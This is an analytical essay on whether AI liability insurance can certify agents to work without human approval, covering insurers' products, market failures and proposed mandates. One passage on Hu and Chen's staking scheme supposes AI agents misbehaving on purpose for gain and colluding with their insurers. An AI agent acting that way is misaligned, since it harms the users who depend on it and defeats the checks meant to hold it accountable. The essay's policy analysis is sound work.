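| AIUC | Hallucination, infringement of intellectual property and data leaks by AI agents | $50 million | Tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Armilla | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents | $25 million | Launched in April 2025; limit raised in January 2026 |
| Munich Re aiSure | A model's failure to perform as well as its vendor guaranteed | Set for each guarantee | Price depends on volume; customers report regularly |
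| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Not given | On sale since January 2026 |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | Not given | On sale since March 2026 |
| Apollo | Liability for autonomous systems and AI agents | Not given | Includes a programme for autonomous vehicles, arranged with Marsh for Uber |

HSB, the American boiler insurer, now belongs to Munich Re.

Unlike ordinary liability insurance, Munich Re's product backs a vendor's promise to its customers that an AI system will perform at a certain level. For example, a vendor might guarantee a retailer that its refund agent will decide at least 98% of cases correctly. If an agreed check showed that the agent had decided only 94% correctly, the vendor would owe the retailer the amount set in the guarantee, and Munich Re would bear the cost. This gives Munich Re a reason to study how often the agent is wrong. But unless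 the contract tied the payment to losses, the retailer would receive the same amount whether the extra mistakes had cost it $5,000 or $500,000.

A limit of $50 million would be ample for the retailer, which needs $1 million. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than those now on sale, and that the products are expensive, often narrow and in short supply. They also recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, which would include hallucinations. A policy that covered hallucinations by agents but contained that exclusion could leave the retailer with very little cover.

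### Counting 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, the most systematic survey of the market, compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as they stood in May 2026. Fourteen are affirmative products, six are older kinds of insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled their disagreements by discussion.

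| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or too little public evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

AIUC's product appears to cover the most threats, 44 of the 55. A cyber policy from the insurer Coalition appears to cover 41, Armilla 30, Testudo 22, Apollo 16 and Munich Re 12. W. R. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for 39 of them.

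These counts describe what insurers publicly claim to cover. If a product page named hallucination, the coders marked it as covered, even though the contract might restrict that cover heavily. The paper therefore calls its figures for affirmative cover upper bounds. The 55 threats also overlap. For example, direct and indirect prompt injection count separately although they nearly always occur together, so a product marked as covering 44 threats doesn't necessarily cover 44 distinct kinds of loss.

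The finding that covered combinations outnumber the silent and excluded ones together depends partly on one coding decision. The coders marked the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, because the published wording names generative AI and little else directly. The paper accepts that the phrase "arising out of" could exclude much more. If the forms excluded as many threats as W. R. Berkley's does, and had no position on the additional threats before, the covered share would fall from 52.7% to about 49%.

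The survey is more useful for finding gaps. None of the 26 products clearly covers or excludes losses from the lethal trifecta, the combination of three features that lets an attacker steal data through prompt injection. The refund agent has all three. Cover also bears little relation to reported incidents. Seven products cover model drift, which doesn't appear in the companion study's incident records, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

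### AIUC's certificate

AIUC comes closest to certification by insurance, because it combines a safety standard, tests of the agent and an insurance policy. AIUC first released its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025 and designed it for companies that use AI agents. To prevent hallucinations, for example, the standard prescribes citations that users can see and filters that check an agent's answers against source documents. An agent must also pass third-party tests.

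Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives: the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 42001, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI. All three require or recommend reliability tests, but none sets a minimum score. AIUC-1 sets minimum scores and requires retesting every quarter, and its requirements are also revised every quarter. That suits a technology that changes every few months, though Trout and colleagues also describe AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than ISO 42001. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that provide the underlying models.

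An AIUC-1 certificate wouldn't by itself establish that the retailer could do without a clerk. Trout and colleagues point out that two certified agents could share a model and safeguards but carry very different risks if one trades securities on its own and the other summarises documents for a law firm. An underwriter would still have to assess how the retailer used its agent, including which refunds the agent could send without approval. A policy that specified those refunds would come much closer to certifying unsupervised operation than the certificate does.

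AIUC has a conflict of interest because it both writes the standard and sells the insurance. Companies that pass the audit can become insurance customers, so AIUC could gain business by making the standard easier to meet. The defence in Weil's argument is that an insurer loses money if it approves dangerous customers. But AIUC, like Armilla and Testudo, is a managing general agent, which designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers normally pay the claims, while the agent earns a commission and sometimes a share of the profits. AIUC might therefore have much less of its own money at risk than the simple version of the argument assumes.

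AIUC is partly restrained by the outside testers who run the evaluations and by the insurers that supply the capital, who can withdraw it if claims are too high. Trout and colleagues disclose their ties to AIUC and say they compared all four standards using the same criteria and published texts. This helps readers judge the comparison, but it doesn't show whether AIUC would fail a customer it wanted to insure. Better evidence would be the share of applicants that fail the audit and the later claims of those that pass.

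### Do insurers require human approval?

Public information isn't enough to answer this question. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that the wording of signed policies is generally not public. The exclusions are easier to study because ordinary American insurers file their forms with state regulators, but several of the specialist products are surplus-lines policies, which insurers generally don't have to file. None of the public product descriptions above specifies whether the insurer requires human approval, activity logs, a spending cap or a way to stop the agent.

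Indirect evidence suggests that insurers will cover some unsupervised actions. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, which Trout and colleagues define as systems that act "with limited or no human oversight". Apollo covers autonomous vehicles, where nobody can approve each steering decision. Not all insurers, then, are likely to require human approval for every step. But an insurer could cover routine unsupervised actions and still require approval for large payments.

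Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask about human oversight, limits on what the agent can access and how fast it can act, records of past incidents, and evidence that the company can undo a change. These are the right questions for the refund agent, but they are advice to insurers, not a record of what insurers ask. Two surveys that the report cites suggest that insurers may be too easily satisfied. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so this comparison is only suggestive.

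A startup called Harbor wants to build supervision into the cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Automated checks would replace some human approvals, and Harbor would lose money when those checks failed.

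Even a retailer that has bought a policy may not know whether it is covered, because a requirement for human approval can be written in several ways. Suppose the retailer tells its insurer that a clerk approves every refund above $200, then removes the clerk six months later. If the policy makes the clerk's approval a condition of cover, the insurer could refuse to pay for a bad $300 refund. If the approval appears only in the application, the retailer and insurer may argue over whether the change had to be reported. If the insurer used the approval only to set the price, it may still pay, and the premium would rise at renewal.

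The retailer can avoid that argument by agreeing on written terms with its insurer before it removes the clerk. Haynes Boone notes that policy wording is negotiable. The retailer could ask for a clause stating that the policy covers refunds sent without human approval, within the caps of $200 per refund and $5,000 a day. Before agreeing, the insurer would have to decide whether the agent can send those refunds alone.

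## Why might an insurer accept an unsafe agent or refuse a safe one?

An insurer that agreed to cover refunds an AI agent sends without human approval would expect to make money on the policy. That expectation depends partly on how safe the agent is, but also on the policy's payout limit, competitors' prices, the insurer's confidence in its estimate of the risk, and its capital. An insurer can therefore cover an agent that isn't safe to work unsupervised, or refuse to cover one that is.

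### Harm that costs the insurer nothing

Suppose a software company's AI agent writes updates and sends them, without human approval, to a program that thousands of hospitals and airlines use. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update causes $10 billion of harm. The company's insurance policy pays at most $50 million. The insurer's expected loss is 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000 a year, so it would gladly cover the company for a premium of $100,000. Society's expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year.

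The insurer would also have little reason to make the agent safer. Suppose that checking every update would cost $1 million a year and halve the chance of the disaster. The checks would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $25,000 a year in expected claims. The policy limit would have to exceed $2 billion before the insurer saved more than the checks cost.

The company owes its victims the rest, but it can pay only the $200 million it has in assets. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $200,000 a year, so the check would save the company and its insurer no more than $125,000 between them. The hospitals, the airlines and the people who depend on them would bear the other $9.75 billion. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Environmental studies cited by Trout find strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care.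 Large companies can have the same problem if the possible harm is large enough, and they can't always buy much more cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million.

Other harms never lead to a claim, however rich the company is. Suppose the retailer's refund agent wrongly denies ten honest customers a day $30 each, or about $110,000 a year in total. Few people hire a lawyer over $30, so unless a regulator or a class action intervenes, the insurer pays nothing and the retailer keeps the money. If the agent instead overpaid dishonest customers by the same amount in one continuous failure, the retailer could claim for everything above its deductible. The insurer would therefore rather cover an agent that wrongly refuses refunds than one that wrongly pays them.

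Courts also struggle with harms that appear long after their cause. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when some of the insured companies no longer existed. Trout mentions a suggestion that underwriters may charge too little for such risks because they gain from the sale today and leave the claims to their successors. Underwriters might be similarly tempted to undercharge for an agent that helps design buildings, since design mistakes can take years to appear.

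### Cheaper claims without fewer accidents

A liability insurer can reduce its costs by preventing harm or by making it harder for victims to win in court. Suppose claims over an agent's mistakes cost an insurer $20,000 a year. Spending $15,000 on better safeguards would halve that cost, and so would paying a lawyer $3,000 to rewrite the customer's terms of service. Either would save the insurer $10,000 in claims, so only the lawyer is worth paying for. The premium could then fall even though the agent harmed as many people as before.

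Trout thinks insurance fails most severely as a regulator when insurers help clients avoid liability instead of preventing harm. His article on healthy insurance markets describes how, after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then knew less about how to prevent the next attack. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have also focused on coaching them to avoid lawsuits.

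Activity logs could create the same conflict for AI agents. An insurer needs the logs to judge the risk, but a victim's lawyer can use them to show that the insured company ignored earlier mistakes. A liability insurer might therefore prefer that the company keep fewer logs.

The law can reduce this conflict. Trout says that when governments required companies to disclose data breaches, insurers and their customers had less room to hide problems and turned to reducing harm. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, should help for a similar reason. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's care with the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered most of an industry could keep claims down by discouraging anyone from raising the standard.

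*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further, arguing that insurers can profit from making the world more dangerous. Its example is ransom payments, which help hackers fund more attacks and so increase demand for cyber insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers raise risks deliberately. A single insurer would pay for the extra attacks on its own customers but share the extra demand with its competitors. So this is a weaker reason to distrust an insurer's approval than low limits or legal defence.

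### The most optimistic insurer wins the customer

Competition can lead to false acceptance through what economists call the winner's curse, even if every insurer is honest and has to pay for all the harm. Suppose ten insurers estimate the yearly losses from a large retailer's agent. The true expected loss is $100,000, and each insurer's estimate is right on average, with a standard error of $30,000. The retailer buys from the insurer with the lowest price, which is usually the one that has underestimated the risk most. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about $54,000.

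The curse gets worse with more insurers and with poorer information, as the average lowest estimate shows:

| Insurers competing | Standard error of $10,000 | Standard error of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $94,000 | $83,000 |
| 5 | $88,000 | $65,000 |
| 10 | $85,000 | $54,000 |
| 20 | $81,000 | $44,000 |

The effect on certification is even clearer if the retailer needs only one insurer to accept the agent. Suppose it will dismiss its clerks if anyone offers to cover the agent for less than $60,000. A single insurer would mistakenly quote below that 9% of the time. With ten insurers making independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 62%. An outsider who could see all ten quotes would do much better by averaging them, since the average has a standard error of only about $9,500. If the insurers all relied on the same data, their errors would be more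 alike and shopping around would matter less, but when one insurer was wrong, the others would tend to be wrong too.

Experienced insurers can allow for the winner's curse. If all ten added $46,000 to their estimates, the winner would charge $100,000 on average and break even. But if one newcomer didn't make this adjustment, it would win about half the customers at an average price of about $80,000, and lose about $20,000 on each. Meanwhile, its low prices would make it look like the insurer most confident in AI agents.

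Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, looked for this pattern among American insurers that sold general liability cover in 1980–82, before a crisis in which prices rose sharply. They didn't have the prices of individual policies, so they compared each insurer's first forecast of its claims with its forecast five years later. They expected an insurer that had charged too little to grow quickly and later raise its forecast. On average, insurers raised their forecasts by 19% for accidents in 1980 and 39% for accidents in 1982, and those that raised them more had tended to grow faster.

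Harrington and Danzon then tested whether honest optimism was the cause. If it was, newcomers and other inexperienced insurers should have had the worst forecasts, but they didn't. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers raised their forecasts more and usually grew faster, which suggests they used reinsurance to hide reckless growth from regulators. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, raised their forecasts less. Harrington and Danzon conclude that some insurers charged too little because they had little to lose if they went bankrupt. Customers had little reason to avoid these insurers, because state guarantee funds pay many of the claims when an insurer fails.

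The study included only 16 to 25 newcomers a year, so it doesn't rule out the winner's curse. But reckless pricing damages the case for certification at least as much. Weil's argument depends on insurers losing money when they underestimate a risk, and an insurer with little capital of its own loses mostly other people's money. The same worry applies to managing general agents such as AIUC.

#### When capital is plentiful

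Underpricing can spread to careful insurers. An established insurer has already paid to attract and assess its customers, and it expects to profit when they renew. If a reckless competitor offers the retailer a policy for $10,000, the established insurer may match that price instead of charging $12,600, because $10,000 still covers the $9,000 of expected claims and the lower price may keep the retailer as a customer for years.

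Insurers call a period of low prices and easy cover a soft market. According to Trout, the pressure to underprice in a soft market may also weaken insurers' efforts to prevent losses. A soft market usually ends when claims exceed expectations and use up insurers' capital. Raising new capital is expensive, so insurers sell less cover at higher prices until they have rebuilt their reserves. The retailer might therefore get a low price and few questions one year, and a refusal the next, without changing its agent.

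Some medical malpractice insurers underpriced their policies in the 1990s. *"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) found that among insurers that grew in 1994–99, the faster-growing ones later had to raise their forecasts of claims more. Underpricing was probably more common among insurers that didn't specialise in malpractice. The mistakes took years to emerge. Under policies that covered anything a doctor did wrong during a given year, about a third of the losses were still unpaid five years later.

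Nobody could have learned from the price of malpractice insurance in 1997 or 2003 how much more careful doctors had become between those years. In 1996 and 1997, the median price for three kinds of doctor rose by 2% a year or less after inflation. In 2003 it rose by 17–18%. St. Paul, long the largest malpractice insurer, had left the business at the end of 2001. Rising claims and falling interest rates explain much of the change, and Harrington and colleagues argue only that earlier price-cutting made it worse.

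Trout notes that insurers in a new market such as AI insurance may also charge too little to collect data on losses before their competitors do. Such an insurer might accept the refund agent to find out how often it fails.

### Charging extra for doubt

Insurers can also overcharge for a risk because they don't know its probability, which economists call ambiguity aversion. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) measured it by surveying actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, who all help set prices.

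The underwriters received descriptions of risks that each had a 1% chance of causing a loss and an expected loss of $10,000. In some versions, experts agreed on the probability. In others, 1% was the best estimate but experts disagreed widely. The size of the loss was either known to be $1 million or could be anything from zero to $2 million. The underwriters were told to leave expenses and profit out of their prices. Their answers imply the following average premiums.

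| Risk | Probability and loss known | Experts disagree on probability | Size of loss uncertain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

For the chemical tank, disagreement among experts raised the premium by 54%, although the best estimate of the probability was the same.

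Actuaries reacted even more strongly when all the losses would happen together. They priced a warranty on 100,000 computers that would each cost $100 to repair. With a 1% chance of failure, the fair price was $1 per computer. If all the computers would fail together, the median actuary charged about $1.22 when the probability was known and about $11 when it was ambiguous. The $11 price would be fair only if the chance of failure were 11%. A thousand refund agents built on one model seem closer to this case than to a thousand separate risks.

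These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the surveys used hypothetical risks and many people didn't reply. Kunreuther and colleagues received usable answers from 463 of 1,165 actuaries, 171 underwriters (a response rate of 19%) and 123 of 1,390 reinsurers. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question. But all three groups charged more for ambiguous risks, and some of their notes show how. One actuary calculated an expected loss of $35,000, multiplied it by a "conf factor" of 1.25 and asked for $43,750.

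These adjustments can accumulate. Actuaries recommend a price that already includes a margin for doubt, and underwriters who don't know this may add their own. Reinsurers may add another. If each of the three groups added 25%, the final price would be nearly double the original estimate.

Suppose ambiguity raised the refund agent's premium by 54%, from $12,600 to $19,400. The full cost of unsupervised operation would rise from $23,600 to $30,400. A retailer that paid its clerks $60,000 would still replace them, but one that paid $25,000 would now keep them. It would do so because experts disagreed about the agent, even if the best estimate of its safety was exactly right.

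Some of this caution is sensible. As Trout points out, an insurer that charges more when its information is poor protects itself from the winner's curse. But you can't tell from the final premium alone how much of it reflects danger, how much reflects doubt, and how much competition has lowered it. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit to cover catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI developers, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. If a 10% premium included no margin for doubt or capital, it would mean that the insurer expected to pay out the whole limit once every ten years.

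### Why insurers refuse at any price

Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers about when they would refuse a risk. In the preliminary findings, reinsurers usually accepted a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, though they might charge more. Reinsurers tended to refuse at any price if they suspected the customer was withholding something important or couldn't tell how good the information was. An insurer might therefore refuse a retailer with a safe agent and poor logs but cover one with a riskier agent and excellent records.

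Insurers may refuse safe customers because they can't tell them from unsafe ones, as happened with underground fuel and chemical tanks in the US. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of the country's 1.5 million regulated tanks were leaking. Many of the others could have been sound, but without inspections insurers couldn't identify them, so few offered cover to anybody. Insurers could have required a test, as they could for an agent, but it cost about $1,000 and many small businesses didn't want to pay for it. A refusal usually meant that nobody had inspected the tank, so it was poor evidence of a leak.

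Testing doesn't remove legal uncertainty. An insurer might know how often the refund agent makes false promises to customers and still not know whether courts will make the retailer keep them. One ruling could decide this for every retailer, however careful, so the insurer has reason to refuse them all. Trout concludes from the American liability crises of the 1970s and 1980s that insurers need law that is stable or changes slowly. AI law is far from settled, and CSIS quotes figures showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

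An insurer may also refuse a safe agent because it lacks capital. It may not have enough to cover many agents failing at once, or it may have just paid claims from a hurricane. Earthquake cover in the United States had been profitable up to the early 1990s, but most insurers still didn't want to sell it widely, because a single severe earthquake could bankrupt them.

Current AI exclusions also apply to careful and careless customers alike. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and liability insurers filed for these exclusions in 2026. It calls this "regulating by withdrawal" because the insurers don't tell customers how to get covered.

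### Cyberattacks, terrorism and bonds

Insurers have a fairly good record of pricing cyber risk as a whole. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks cost them about $3 billion and $60 million, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Even among the insurers that take on the most complex risks, the worst hit rarely paid out more than 130% of their premiums in a year. Trout concludes that insurers have priced major incidents fairly well, but by his benchmark a payout below 40% suggests that they are charging too much.

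Cyber insurance payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and premiums then rose too. Trout attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems and gave hackers new ways to deceive people, so he doesn't count it against insurers' ability to price cyber risk. This is generous, because cyber insurers are paid to anticipate how attackers will exploit their customers' weaknesses, and they failed to do so, regardless of what created the opportunity.

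Cyber insurers' profits also depend on covering only a small part of the harm. The NotPetya attack cost the world about $10 billion, of which insurers paid less than a third. The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, a small fraction of the total damage. Good overall results don't show that insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one. CSIS says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods underwriters needed to make customers reduce risk, as well as to price it. Insurers have improved recently, and many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

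Insurers made both kinds of error with terrorism within a few months. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They kept doing so even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

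Insurers were right to raise their estimate of the danger, but the airport hadn't become 275 times as dangerous. They had set the old price without assessing the risk of terrorism, and the new price reflected their depleted capital as well as the danger. Silent cover for AI agents resembles the cover airports had before the attacks. In his article on healthy markets, Trout warns that an AI catastrophe could lead insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way.

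These cases are part of Trout's evidence that insurers do better with risks they have recognised. The distinction between recognised and unrecognised risks is useful, but it is easier to apply after the losses have occurred. Cyber insurers knew about hackers in 2019, but Trout classifies their later losses as a failure to foresee the effects of a pandemic. An insurer considering the refund agent has presumably thought of overpayments and fraud, but it can't know whether it has missed other risks.

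Bond insurance is the closest precedent for using an insurer's promise as a certificate of quality. Companies such as MBIA and Ambac guaranteed the payments on bonds issued by towns and other public bodies. The guaranteed bonds carried the insurer's top credit rating, so investors had little reason to study each town's finances. The business did well for decades because towns rarely default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurers extended their guarantees to securities built from home mortgages. When homeowners across the country defaulted, the insurers faced enormous claims and lost their top ratings. Town bonds lost the benefit of those ratings too, even where the town's finances were sound. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

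Bond insurers complicate Weil's comparison between insurers and credit rating agencies. The agencies had no money at stake when they approved risky mortgage securities, but the bond insurers did, and they approved many of them anyway. Their good record of insuring towns' bonds had made their guarantee look reliable for a very different risk. An insurer that had covered refund agents profitably for years could make the same mistake if it began to certify agents that trade securities.

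### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Legal scholars have long debated whether insurers can act as private regulators. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the sceptical case in 2022, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied it to AI in 2025. Trout's December 2025 paper is partly a reply to them.

Schwarcz and Wolff draw on the experience of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price how carefully an individual AI company behaves. As Trout describes their view, premiums will depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as the company's size and the sector where customers use its products. If they are right, certification fails, because a careful company and a careless one of the same size would pay the same premium.

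Trout accepts much of this. He argues that even crude premiums can restrain the industry. That is a reasonable defence of insurance as an incentive, but it means accepting that an insurer's approval may not distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one. His other reply is more useful for certification. An insurer that can't measure a company's overall care may still be able to refuse cover unless the company takes a specific precaution. Cyber insurers, for example, now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. If the insurer checks, a policy can be evidence that the customer has taken the precaution, but not that the precaution is enough.

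Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer may not profit from making its customers safer. If it pays for research that makes refund agents more reliable, a competitor that didn't pay can offer those customers a lower premium. Trout agrees that this discourages insurers in competitive markets from funding such work, and cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. This argument concerns only the incentive to make agents safer, so an insurer that spent nothing on research could still be a good judge of which agents are safe.

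The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed, but the pattern fits Trout's theory. In some studies, insurance for frequent, minor pollution led companies to pollute more, while insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. Trout argues this is because companies already have good reasons to prevent frequent accidents but tend to neglect rare ones that they may never have to pay for. An insurer with a lot to lose from a rare accident can't wait to learn about the risk from claims, so it has to study the customer in advance. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

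In one study of American drivers, insurers offered possible discounts to those who agreed to have their driving monitored. The drivers who accepted were already safer than the others, and they became 30% safer still once the monitoring began. The improvement is evidence that insurers can change behaviour, but the initial difference matters more for certification because it means a customer's willingness to be monitored can indicate its risk. An insurer could make the retailer a similar offer, and a refusal to share the agent's logs might suggest that the agent is riskier.

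Trout's theory implies that insurance would do little to make the refund agent safer. Most of the agent's mistakes are small and affect the retailer or its customers, and the retailer already has reason to correct many of them. Trout expects pressure from insurers to help most with risks like those posed by the software company's update agent. But with a $50 million policy limit, the insurer would bear only 0.5% of a $10 billion disaster, so it would have little reason to apply that pressure.

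## What rule could tie an agent's freedom to its insurance?

The software company's insurer would take more interest in the update agent if the insurer stood to lose more than $50 million. A law could require a larger policy, but several other proposals would also link an agent's freedom to its insurance. Customers could refuse to deal with uninsured agents. The state could require everyone who runs an agent to hold a minimum amount of cover. Trout would instead require the developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophes. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, wants companies in the same industry to insure each other, as shipowners do. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose that insurers put down a deposit that they would lose if an agent misbehaves.

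| Design | Who bears the loss | Who checks the agent | What ends unsupervised operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover that customers demand | The insurer up to the limit, then the company | The insurer or an auditor it accepts | The customer enforces its contract when cover lapses |
| Compulsory minimum cover | The insurer up to the limit, then the company | The insurer; officials check that a policy exists | The company loses its policy |
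| Trout's narrow mandate | A mutual or joint insurer, for catastrophes only | The insurer, which checks the model's developer | Nothing, for a single agent; the developer must stay insured |
| Afroze's industry pools | All members, then reinsurers | The pool's professional staff | The pool suspends the member |
| Hu and Chen's stakes | The insurer that deposited the stake | The insurer, with an arbitrator for disputes | The agent can no longer show proof of cover |

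### Cover that customers demand

A large company can already refuse to buy from a vendor whose agent has no insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers give full cover only to companies that test their AI systems, document them and plan for incidents. The essay cites cyber insurance as proof that this works, but CSIS found that cyber insurers never developed good ways to verify what customers told them.

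This design needs no new law. A hotel chain could require the vendor of its booking agent to carry $5 million of cover for unsupervised bookings and to tell the chain within a day if the policy is cancelled. The chain would then know when to bring its own staff back. But the contract would protect only the chain, and its guests have no say in it. The retailer's customers are unlikely to ask about its insurance before they buy something.

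### Making insurance compulsory

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends that American lawmakers require insurance for certain AI applications. It also recommends strict liability for some harms, and wider use of punitive damages where a catastrophe would be too large to insure.

A single minimum insurance limit for all agents would be hard to set. A limit of $100 million is 200 times the cost of the refund agent's serious failure, but only 1% of the cost of the disaster that the software company's agent could cause.

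Trout predicts what would happen if the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, and let insurers write their own exclusions. Several insurers would compete to sell it, and some would charge too little to win customers and collect data. Most would wait to learn from claims how risky AI is, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest AI companies would use "captives", insurers that they own and that cover only them, so a captive's approval would mean little more than the company's approval of itself.

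### A mutual for model developers

Trout's own proposal would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, an attack with a biological weapon, or a failure that spreads through many AI agents. The insurer could not exclude these events, would need a high financial strength rating, and could not be a captive (an insurer owned by those it insures).

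Insurers willing to sell this cover would be hard to find. After talking to insurers, Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer of their own. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price.

Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to press a careless member to improve, and they know the technology well enough to recognise carelessness. AI developers could form a mutual and lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done. But it would have too few members to spread losses widely. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would owe $400 million. Members would also be judging their competitors,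 and might agree on safety rules that suit them all.

This mandate could fill a gap in the retailer's cover, though it would not decide whether the retailer can do without clerks. In the earlier example of 10,000 retailers whose policies excluded shared model failures, one fault left them with $3 billion of losses. A $2 billion policy held by the model's developer could pay two-thirds of that if the mandate included such faults and the law made the developer liable for them.

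### Pools modelled on shipowners' clubs

In 1855, British shipowners formed the first of the clubs that Afroze uses as a model, after a new law exposed them to claims that ordinary marine insurers would not cover, such as those for injured crew. Twelve clubs now insure over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Afroze proposes similar pools for companies that supply or use AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 hiring decisions a year. Members would elect the board, and professional staff would assess risks and handle claims. The basic requirements could include written tests, incident reports and human involvement in high-impact decisions. Human review would then be a condition of insurance, so insured companies would still need it.

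A victim would claim directly from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a negligent member. This would help a job applicant who can't tell whether the employer or its software vendor caused an unfair rejection. But members could become careless if the pool seldom pursued them. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds that exist only to compensate victims, such as the American oil-spill fund, which depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Afroze's pools should create less moral hazard, because safer members would pay less.

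The pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its problems. The law would have to make the member stop using its agents during the suspension, or return them to human supervision. Otherwise, victims would be left without cover just when the pool had found the agents unsafe.

Shared failures would also be harder for these pools to cover than for shipowners, whose ships seldom all sink at once. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a loss, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. If the retailers in the earlier example had belonged to such a pool, reinsurers would have paid over 80% of their $3.07 billion shared loss. The shipping clubs have reinsurance of up to $3.1 billion per claim, but they have been operating for 170 years.

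### Insurers that stake money

Hu and Chen design their scheme for a future in which AI agents hire and pay each other over open networks. The insurers might be AI agents too. An insurer collects premiums and deposits a stake in a shared registry, where it is linked to the identity of the insured agent. The agent must prove it is insured before it takes on high-stakes work. In return for the stake, the insurer can read the agent's private logs through secure hardware that hides them from everyone else.

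A user who suffers a loss files a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post a bond and call in an arbitrator. Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium if three conditions hold:

2*L* + *B* > *F*,  *S*_I ≥ *L*,  *S*_A + *V* > *G*.

Here *L* is the user's loss, *B* is the bond, *F* is the arbitrator's fee and *S*_I is the insurer's stake. The agent gains *G* by misbehaving, but it loses its own deposit *S*_A and its future business, worth *V*. The first condition makes a valid claim worth pursuing. It should be *L* + *B* > *F*, because the proof subtracts the user's loss when they give up but not when they go to arbitration.

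More seriously, the proof treats misbehaviour as a choice made for gain. That may describe a vendor that programs its agent to cheat, but the refund agent gains nothing by misreading the returns policy, so the threat of a penalty won't prevent the error. The proof also assumes that the arbitrator never makes a mistake, and it leaves out the insurer's decision about how carefully to check the agent. Hu and Chen list correlated failures, collusion between insurers and agents, and frequent model updates as open problems.

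The stakes would be expensive as well. If each one had to cover a $1 million loss, an insurer with 10,000 policies would have to lock up $10 billion. At the 8% cost of capital used earlier, that comes to $80,000 a year per policy, compared with about $200 for an ordinary insurer whose customers have independent claims. The insurer would then have enough money to pay everyone even if all the agents failed together. It could cut the cost by using one stake to back several agents, but then it might not be able to pay every claim if those agents failed together.

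### What the law requires now

No jurisdiction appears to require insurance specifically for AI agents. The closest precedent concerns driverless cars. California's Vehicle Code requires companies that test or deploy them on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in claims, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance.

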